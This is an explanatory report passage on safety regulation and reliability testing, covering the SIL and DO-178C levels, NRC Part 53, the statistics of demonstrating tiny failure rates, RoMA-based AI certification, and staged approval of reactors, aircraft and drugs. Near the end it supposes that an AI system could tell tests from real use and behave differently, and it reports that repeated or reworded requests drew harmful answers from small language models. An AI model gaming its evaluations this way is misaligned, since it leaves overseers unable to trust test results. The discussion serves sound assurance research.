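| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
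| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shutdown system needs SIL 2, but a system in the SIL 2 band can still miss the target, as one that failed 9 times in 1,000 demands would. The standard also sets a minimum amount of hardware redundancy for each level, so good failure rates alone are not enough. The calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown system are independent. If both rely on the same pressure pipe and it gets blocked, the answer is wrong for the same reason as in the generator example.

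### Why software gets a level of rigour

Engineers can measure how often a type of pump fails by watching many pumps wear out, but software does not wear out. A program with an error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise, which engineers rarely know in advance. A second copy of the program does not provide a backup, because it contains the same error. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, a number grew too large for the space that programmers had given it. The backup guidance unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran the same software, shut down within a tenth of a second. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

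No practical test programme is long enough to demonstrate a software failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Aviation authorities therefore specify how carefully a company must develop the software. The required level of care, called the design assurance level, rises with the severity of a failure's consequences. DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American aviation standards body RTCA, sets out the details for software, and the FAA accepts it as a way to comply with its rules.

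| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Software whose failure would have no effect on safety is at level E and has no objectives to meet. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own. Aviation guidelines also let a manufacturer develop two independent systems to level B, rather than level A, if both would have to fail before a catastrophe.

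DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level, and it warns safety analysts not to use the levels as failure rates. Stricter development plausibly leaves fewer errors, but nobody has data to show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

The levels also depend on someone judging the severity correctly. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the automated flight-control feature as "major" in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. Boeing also let the software act on a single sensor's reading. When that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down, as its specification required. The error was in the specification, so more careful programming would not have helped.

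### Requirements that hold whatever the estimate says

Regulators keep minimum requirements partly because the estimates can be wrong. Many of these requirements rest on defence in depth, which a University of Idaho textbook describes as using redundant and diverse systems, or several barriers, to make accidents rarer or less harmful. In a typical reactor, radioactive material would have to escape the metal tubes around the fuel, then the reactor vessel and its pipes, and finally the containment building.

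The single-failure criterion is a stricter rule about individual systems. In the American version, designers assume that an accident has begun and that one component in the safety system then fails. They must show that the system would still do its job, whichever component fails. They may not argue that the failure is too unlikely to matter.

Under such a rule, a company cannot justify removing a backup pump by submitting a more optimistic failure rate. The rule also gives some protection against mistakes in the PRA. If the first pump fails ten times as often as the analysts thought, the plant still has the backup.

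But the criterion is a poor guide to the total risk. The two generators in the example satisfy it, since either can do the job alone, yet the plant misses its safety target. Fukushima had far more backup generators than the criterion would require, and the tsunami disabled nearly all of them. The criterion can also force a designer to duplicate a valve that contributes almost nothing to the risk. Fixed requirements and risk estimates therefore catch different mistakes, and regulators have usually kept both.

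### Part 53 drops the single-failure criterion

Part 53, the optional American rule for new reactors, gives more weight to risk estimates and does not require applicants to meet the single-failure criterion. According to NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's summary of the rule, the criterion does not account for how much a component matters to the safety of the whole plant. The NRC relies instead on risk evaluation, defence in depth and monitoring of equipment performance. It also dropped the requirement for a separate study of aircraft impacts, because applicants must already consider events that could destroy large areas of a plant.

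Part 53 keeps some of the old protection. Across the range of accidents they analyse for the risk evaluation, designers may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or operating programme, however robust. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explains how this differs from the old criterion. If a cooling system had only one pump, the old criterion would require a second, because losing the first would disable the system. Under Part 53, one pump may be enough if something else, such as air flowing naturally past the reactor vessel, would also deal with the accident.

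The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the NRC to delete this section on defence in depth. It argued that the section prescribes measures when it should define an outcome, and that the older rules contain no such section. The NRC answered that the older rules achieve defence in depth through detailed requirements for each layer of protection. If Part 53 had neither those requirements nor a general one, a company could propose a plant with measures to prevent accidents but none to limit the damage.

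Supporters of the new approach say that the older rules suit only one kind of reactor. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a think tank that favours nuclear power, compares them to a law requiring every vehicle to have four wheels, which suits cars but excludes motorcycles. Designers of reactors cooled by gas or molten salt had to request exemptions from requirements written for water-cooled plants. The NRC also argues for realistic risk estimates because making pessimistic assumptions throughout an analysis can hide which parts of a design matter most.

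The Breakthrough Institute still thinks the rule is too rigid, because the ban on relying on a single feature can force companies to add safety layers that barely reduce the risk, for instance in a reactor whose physics makes it shut itself down as it heats up. The institute also thinks the rule is too vague, because it never defines what is safe enough, and expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks as a result.

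The case against the rule begins with the lack of experience with new designs. In *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists about an early draft, Edwin Lyman (2022) argued that the NRC should use risk estimates only as far as a well-validated PRA supports them, and should cover the remaining uncertainty with fixed requirements. For new features, he wanted companies to test a prototype unless they could show that another method gave the same assurance. He also pointed out that the average core damage frequency of American plants had fallen tenfold since 1990. A new reactor could therefore meet the old safety goals and still be more dangerous than the plants already running.

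The two sides disagree about whether to require a full PRA when data are scarce. The Breakthrough Institute welcomes the option of using another systematic evaluation instead, because some new technologies lack the operating history that a PRA needs. Lyman had objected to a similar option in the draft, arguing that there is no valid way to base licensing on risk without a PRA. Another commenter proposed that a small panel of specialists judge each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. The NRC replied that pre-application talks, the review itself and later inspections could largely serve the same purpose as the panel.

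Lyman's argument is the stronger one for new types of reactor, because their designers have the least evidence about failure rates and may not yet know all the initiating events. The remaining ban on relying on a single feature answers part of his objection. It would not prevent one flood or maintenance error from disabling two features at once, but neither would the single-failure criterion. No reactor has yet operated under Part 53, so nobody can compare the results.

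In July 2026 the NRC proposed to extend the approach to reactors under the older rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let companies depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption and propose risk-based alternatives to other fixed requirements. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Under the accompanying draft guidance, designers could leave out most initiating events that they expect less than once in a million reactor-years. Decisions about which hazards to design for would then depend heavily on estimates of how often rare floods and earthquakes occur.

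The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, supports the proposal with reservations. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), its letter to the NRC's chairman, warns that removing fixed requirements could accidentally create new weaknesses. One concern is changes to operating plants. Operators may make minor changes without asking the NRC first, and the proposal would let them use a PRA to show that a change is minor. The change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million a year to the core damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

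In the generator example, the assumption about shared causes by itself changed the result by about twenty times that permitted increase. Operators would also have to show that they had kept defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and this requirement should catch some of these errors. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found little guidance on how to judge either, and it recommended that NRC staff examine those judgements when they audit the first changes that operators approve for themselves.

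## How much testing a very small failure probability requires

A short calculation shows why testing alone cannot demonstrate that aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours. The calculation also matters for AI because some researchers now propose certifying AI systems by statistical testing.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability d each time it runs, and that testers run it n times under realistic conditions. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − d)ⁿ. Testers want a system that misses the limit to have only a small chance, a, of passing. They therefore choose n so that

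(1 − d)ⁿ = a,

which for small d gives

n ≈ ln(1/a) ÷ d,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99 percent confidence, a is 0.01 and ln(100) is about 4.6, so a limit of one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 6.6 billion.

The same formula works for hours of operation. One copy running day and night would take 525,000 years to reach 4.6 billion hours, and 1,000 copies would take 525 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

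Systems that act rarely are easier to test, because testers can run through many years of use quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and testers can check ten a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. They expected few control systems to benefit, since a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second.

Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical result from 1963, gives a much larger number. It applies to any independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1, and it limits the chance that their true average exceeds the measured average by t or more to e^(−2nt²). If testers see no failures, the measured average is 0 and t must equal d, so

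n = ln(1/a) ÷ (2d²).

| Limit on failure probability | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence | Tests under Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At 1,000 tests a second, 4.6 billion tests take 53 days and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ take 73 million years. The inequality requires so many tests because it has to hold even for measurements that vary widely. Results that are almost always 0 vary very little, but the inequality doesn't take that into account.

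### Evidence from outside the tests

Engineers have tried to shorten testing by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why the returns diminish. In one military-style command system, the test time needed rose from 22 times the average time between failures after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones take far longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

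Adding a second, separately written program does not solve the problem either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that even if the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much prior belief could reduce the testing needed. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for a billion hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another billion without failing. Claiming more after less testing requires strong evidence from other sources. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12. A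 mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. Combining such evidence supports a stronger claim, but they judged that the gain falls short of the several orders of magnitude that some systems need.

They advised designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with 46,000 failure-free runs, and other safeguards have to provide the rest of the reliability the system needs.

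*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) later made the role of prior belief more exact. Its method for driverless cars requires engineers to state only how confident they are, before road tests, that the car meets a strict design goal. The calculation then assumes the least favourable belief consistent with that statement. Suppose the goal is one failure per 100 billion miles, and the engineers want 99 percent confidence that the rate is no more than one per billion miles. If they start out 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal, they need about 2.4 billion failure-free miles. At 98 percent they need about 0.7 billion, and at 99 percent they need none, because they already have the required confidence.

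So the method can save a lot of driving, but only if engineers can justify near-certainty beforehand. They might justify it for a simple shutdown program, which may contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out assuming that driving software is free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing confidence from simpler safety subsystems that can stop the car. Without such help, a car would need hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of test miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock.

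A company can also limit the harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which each deployment step depends on how much safe operation the earlier steps have produced. This keeps the number of people exposed small while the failure rate is uncertain, but it does not prove in advance that the rate is tiny.

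Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and acknowledged that cheaper computing had removed part of the old obstacle. Testers can now simulate enormous numbers of runs, but they must then trust the simulator and the program that judges whether each result is correct. If that program misses a certain kind of failure, a system could pass 4.6 billion runs and still fail in that way. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had turned their earlier argument into a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

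### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical method for certifying high-risk AI systems. They object that current rules, including the EU AI Act, require evidence of safety without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Under their plan, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle, such as camera images with a given amount of glare. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure probability. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

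The plan has clear advantages. The authority has to state its value judgement publicly before anyone runs a test. Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing inside the system, and if they get a different result, they have grounds to challenge the certificate. A major update or a new use requires a new certificate.

Levy and Perl take aviation's one in a billion as their model. But in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation authorities for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting good development practice in place of proof. Levy and Perl are therefore asking for a kind of proof that the authorities have never required for aircraft software.

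### How RoMA and gRoMA work

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduces the test, which estimates how often small random disturbances, such as scratches on a lens, make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Such failures can be too rare to count, so the test estimates their probability from how close the network comes to failing.

For a single image, the program makes about 1,000 slightly and randomly altered copies and runs them through the network. The network gives each possible label a confidence score, and the program records the highest score for any wrong label. It then checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again. If they still do not fit, it stops without a result. Otherwise, it uses their average and standard deviation to calculate how often a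 wrong label would score above a chosen level, such as 60 percent. In one example, the scores averaged 49.9 percent with a standard deviation of 5.9, which gives a failure probability of about 4 percent.

Fewer than 13 percent of the 10,000 test images produced a bell curve without rescaling. With rescaling, the program gave a result in 82 percent of runs in one experiment and 90 percent in another. Averaging only the runs that gave a result could understate the risk if the images without one are riskier.

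A result for one image is weak evidence about a whole system, so Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method to categories such as "airplane" or "cat". Their program runs RoMA on 100 images from a category and averages the scores. The categories scored between 99.52 and 99.91 percent, with an allowed error of five percentage points. The best category therefore had an estimated failure probability of 0.09 percent, but within that margin the true value could be above 5 percent.

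They used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that the chance of a larger error was at most 0.16 percent. This assumes that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their average. If scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the upper limit on that chance would be 61 percent with only 100 images.

gRoMA also skips any image that the network gets wrong before the program disturbs it. The network in this experiment misclassified 6.3 percent of ordinary test images, and none of those mistakes lowered its score. For a braking system, a certificate on these terms would leave out pedestrians whom the network misses in a perfectly clear picture.

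### What the validation covered

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides all possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until it can label each one safe or unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact answer. On five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, RoMA produced estimates in under 16 minutes, but Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no exact value for comparison. Levy and Perl report RoMA's accuracy in a passage about the collision-avoidance networks, but it was measured only on the artificial ones.

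The six artificial networks failed on between 11 and 95 percent of inputs. Estimating rates this high doesn't require a bell curve, because counting the failures among 10,000 random inputs would usually also be accurate to within one percentage point.

Language was harder for RoMA. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested whether two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, could tell positive sentences from negative ones. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores fitted a bell curve for 82 percent of sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not fit even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still good. It put the share of correct answers at 94.44 and 93.94 percent, compared with 94.61 and 93.84 percent in an exhaustive check of the typing errors. But failures were again common, at about one in 18.

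Levy and Perl accept that the method offers no formal guarantee when the scores do not fit. One of their remedies is to redefine the inputs until the scores fit, for instance by testing similar words instead of typing errors, and to mark the rest as uncertified. The certificate would then cover word swaps but not the typing errors that real users make.

### The braking example

To show how certification might work, Levy and Perl describe an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They set a limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. The developer multiplies the probability of failure under each condition by how often the car meets that condition, and the results must add up to no more than the limit. If scratches affect one hour in 100, the failure rate with a scratched lens can be up to 100 times the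 scratches' share of the limit.

The example is a design for a certification that nobody has carried out. Levy and Perl report no test images, sample size or failure rate, and they leave trials on a real system to future work. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size needed to certify a failure probability of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. They do not give the result, which is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. They warn that the inequality is conservative, so a test based on it could reject safe systems. At this limit no system could pass, because no developer could finish the test.

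The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. Butler and Finelli had shown how to convert between the two. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every misread image caused an accident, the limit per image would be about 2.8 in 100 trillion. Testers would need about 170 trillion failure-free images. A single misread image will seldom cause an accident, but successive images look alike, so the network may misread many in a row. Developers would need evidence about such runs of errors before they could convert the limit.

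### From one percent to one in a billion

A method validated to within one percentage point cannot support a claim that a system's failure probability is at most one in a billion, because one percentage point is ten million times that limit. The method could estimate zero for both a system that fails once in 200 uses and one that fails once in a billion, and both estimates would be within the validated error.

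RoMA can use the bell curve to calculate probabilities far smaller than any it could count, but the calculation depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. On a bell curve, one in a billion lies six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three. Suppose that one altered image in 10,000 triggers an unrelated fault and always fails. A sample of 1,000 would miss the fault nine times out of ten. The sampled scores could then fit the curve perfectly and yield an estimate of one in a billion, when the true figure is 100,000 times higher.

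Averaging over many images has the same problem. If one image in 100 million fails under every disturbance, the system's average failure probability is at least ten times the limit, yet a sample of 10,000 images would almost certainly not include such an image. Levy and Perl themselves mention the danger of a narrow but catastrophic weakness that random sampling fails to find.

Some methods can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer samples. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) can estimate the probability of a harmful answer from only 500 samples when that probability is about one in 10,000. The researchers checked such estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples for each request. Checking an estimate of one in a billion that way would require billions of tests.

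For less strict limits, counting failures is often enough. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, which is manageable for most software and doesn't require a bell curve. An authority could therefore adopt the public limit from Levy and Perl's plan and check it with a simpler test.

### When the tests do not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in actual use. Levy and Katz designed RoMA for accidental disturbances and excluded malicious ones. A fault that occurs on one input in a billion may never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker can search for that input and share it with others. If the attacker uses it every time, the failure probability for that attacker is close to 1.

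Attackers can also repeat a request many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small language models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful response to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

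Changed conditions can invalidate a certificate even without an attacker. Suppose a car fails once in every 1,000 encounters with a road marking that appears in one in a million test scenes. That adds one in a billion to its overall failure probability. If the company sells the car in a country where one scene in 100 has that marking, the contribution rises to one in 100,000. Levy and Perl would treat the old certificate as invalid there, but someone has to notice that conditions have changed. They suggest an automatic monitor that makes the car stop safely when it meets conditions outside the certified range.

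Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. More tests of the same kind would have given the same misleading result. Similarly, if an AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently, 4.6 billion successes put an upper limit only on its failure probability during tests. Testers can make their tests more like real use, or draw samples from real use. They would still need separate evidence that the system cannot tell the difference, because it could pass every test either way.

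## Approval before operation: checks on design and construction

Tests on a finished system usually cannot show that a catastrophe is rare enough, so regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines start their checks long before completion. They review the design, follow construction or trials, and give permission one stage at a time. Each approval also limits which decisions regulators may reopen later. Companies value this limit almost as much as the approval itself, because they borrow money and build on the assumption that the approval will stand.

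### Licensing a reactor

American regulators licensed every power reactor in the country in two steps, except the newest two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes both routes. Under the older, two-step route, a company first applies for a construction permit by submitting a detailed study of the site but only a general description of the reactor. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the application. Opponents can take their objections to a panel of administrative judges, then to the commissioners and finally to a federal court. A company with a permit may start building, and it completes the design during construction. It needs an operating licence before it loads fuel, and the NRC can still refuse the licence or demand changes when the plant is nearly complete.

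A construction permit does not guarantee that a plant will operate. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island received one in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began to require detailed plans for evacuating nearby residents, and in 1983 the county decided that no evacuation could work and refused to take part. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation.

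In 1989 the NRC created a second route, the combined licence, which permits both construction and operation. The company must submit a much more complete design at the start. In return, the licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the plant must pass before fuel loading, with a criterion for each. An item might require the company to run a cooling pump and show that it delivers a stated flow. Vogtle 3 had 398 such items, and the NRC confirmed in August 2022, ten years after it issued the licence, that the plant had met them all. If the company builds what the licence describes, the NRC has little scope to add requirements at the end.

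Companies can settle some questions even earlier. An early site permit approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. The NRC can also certify a reactor design before a site is chosen, and every later buyer of that design can rely on the certification. The NRC cannot re-examine the issues these approvals resolved unless significant new information calls its conclusions into question. It can still order changes to any reactor if adequate protection of the public requires them, or if their benefits justify the cost.

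Britain's equivalent of a design certification is the generic design assessment, a voluntary process that ONR runs with the environmental regulators. The designer submits a safety case, and the assessors work from its general claims down to the detailed evidence, publishing their findings as they go. If satisfied, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation, which is valid for ten years. ONR gave the reactor design now being built at Hinkley Point C an interim acceptance in 2011, with 31 unresolved issues that the designers took another year to close. Even a full confirmation does not permit construction. The operator still needs a site licence, and ONR keeps its hold points, such as the one before the first safety-related concrete is poured, so it has more chances than the NRC to stop a project midway.

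### Certifying an aircraft

Aviation regulators approve the design, the factory and each aircraft separately. For a type certificate, which covers the design, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. The manufacturer then submits drawings, analyses and test results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA can refuse the certificate or add special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. The certificate has no expiry date.

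The FAA then checks that the factory can consistently build the approved design. A production certificate depends on the manufacturer's quality system, including how it controls suppliers and records repairs on the assembly line. Lastly, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which attests that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Production errors can make even an excellently designed aircraft unsafe. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had removed it for a repair and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place.

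A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can apply to amend the old type certificate. The parts it changes must normally meet current rules, but the FAA allows exceptions where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. The unchanged parts don't have to be updated.

### Testing a medicine on more and more people

For medicines, the stages also limit how many people a bad product can hurt. Before the first human trial in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an independent ethics board approves it. The FDA can halt a trial at any time.

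Drug trials go through three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The company then applies for marketing approval, and FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists re-examine the data while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application. It may approve the drug or refuse and list what is missing.

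The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's American trade association, calculated with two data firms how many candidates passed each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that moved on | Left from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 87 |
| Application for approval | 90.6% | 79 |

Other methods give different totals. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) inferred steps missing from the trial records and put the overall share at 13.8 percent for an earlier period. Companies also drop some candidates for commercial reasons, so not every loss is a failed safety check. Still, the FDA turns down few of the applications it receives, because the trials it requires have already eliminated most candidates, with phase 2 eliminating the most.

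FDA approval of a drug covers a particular use, dose and label. The company may not advertise the drug for anything else, although doctors may prescribe it as they see fit. A new use requires new evidence, so approval settles less than it does in aviation, where one certificate covers the aircraft on every route it will fly.

### Why late checks are hard to act on

Changes cost more once a company has started building, and interest on its loans makes this worse. Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a finished plant that cost $10 billion, all of it borrowed at 7 percent. Each year of repairs adds $700 million in interest, on top of the cost of the work. The regulator has the same legal power to refuse approval as it had at the design stage, but using that power takes far more courage because the regulator, and the politicians who will hear about the decision, know how much a delay would cost.

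Early approval fixes the design when the engineers know least about how to build it, which the National Academies name as a drawback of both the design certification and the combined licence. At Vogtle, inspectors found in 2012 that the steel reinforcement for the reactor's foundation did not match the certified design. The builders argued that their version was sound, and the NRC eventually agreed, but the builders still had to obtain a licence amendment before they could pour the concrete in March 2013. Larger changes followed as construction exposed more problems, and these changes account for part of the plant's long delay.

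One remedy is to build a first plant under the two-step route, correct the design during construction, and only then have it certified for later buyers. This suits a company that can afford a demonstration plant, and the later buyers benefit most.

Design approval can also preserve a weakness. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved each new generation by amending that certificate. By the time of the 737 MAX, the rules required a system that displays warnings to the pilots in order of importance. Boeing asked for an exception because it estimated that fitting one would cost more than $10 billion, and the FAA agreed. The earlier approvals had all followed the rules of their day, but each one made it more expensive to change the old cockpit.

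### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 people belonged to a unit that made findings on the agency's behalf, while an FAA office of fewer than 50 supervised them. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft best. But Boeing pays them, and they have to report problems that could delay its products.

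According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to a unit within Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the plans for the flight controls, so Boeing's unit approved the safety assessment that covered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that pushed the nose down in both fatal crashes.

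Boeing had designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to moving the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but the inspector general found that the engineers responsible for certification did not, nor did the officials who decided what pilots had to learn. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

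An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA was too unfamiliar with the system to judge it independently. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

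Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The grounding that followed the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion. Boeing could have built the main repair into the original design for a tiny fraction of that. The repair made the software compare two sensors and activate only once.

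Delegation was only part of the problem. A staged check covers only the design that the reviewers saw, and the FAA had chosen which plans to keep based on an early description of the system. It could take back any plan it had delegated, but no rule required Boeing to tell it when the system changed.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The act still allows the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers' employees, but the FAA must approve each of them, and managers who pressure them face penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

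Results so far are mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the act reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety, and warned that employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation. The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022, but that month, before the ban took effect, Congress exempted the last two MAX versions on condition that Boeing add other safety features. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for each new MAX. It renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in June 2025, and that September it let the company resume part of the certificate work, in alternate weeks.

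### What approval costs

Requiring approval before operation can do harm that nobody counts. Victims and journalists can trace deaths from a dangerous product to the regulator that allowed it, but the people who would have benefited from a good product that was delayed usually never find out. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for one more study, even when more people will die during the delay than the study could save.

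American nuclear power is the usual example. Vogtle 3 and 4 began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The National Academies put the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees for a licence at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's analyses, tests and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. The company must spend this money before it knows whether it will get permission, and few start-ups can raise that much. Coal and gas plants keep running while reactors go unbuilt, and Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide.

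The timing of Vogtle's delays suggests other causes too. Its owners applied in March 2008 and received their licence in February 2012. Nearly all of the overrun came afterwards, from unfinished drawings, poor work by suppliers and the bankruptcy of the designer, Westinghouse. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analysed American plants over five decades and found that indirect expenses such as supervision made up more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. In recent projects, workers accomplished as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. Safety rules explained part of the increase, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of bad management, since a supervisor may be there because a rule requires documents for every weld.

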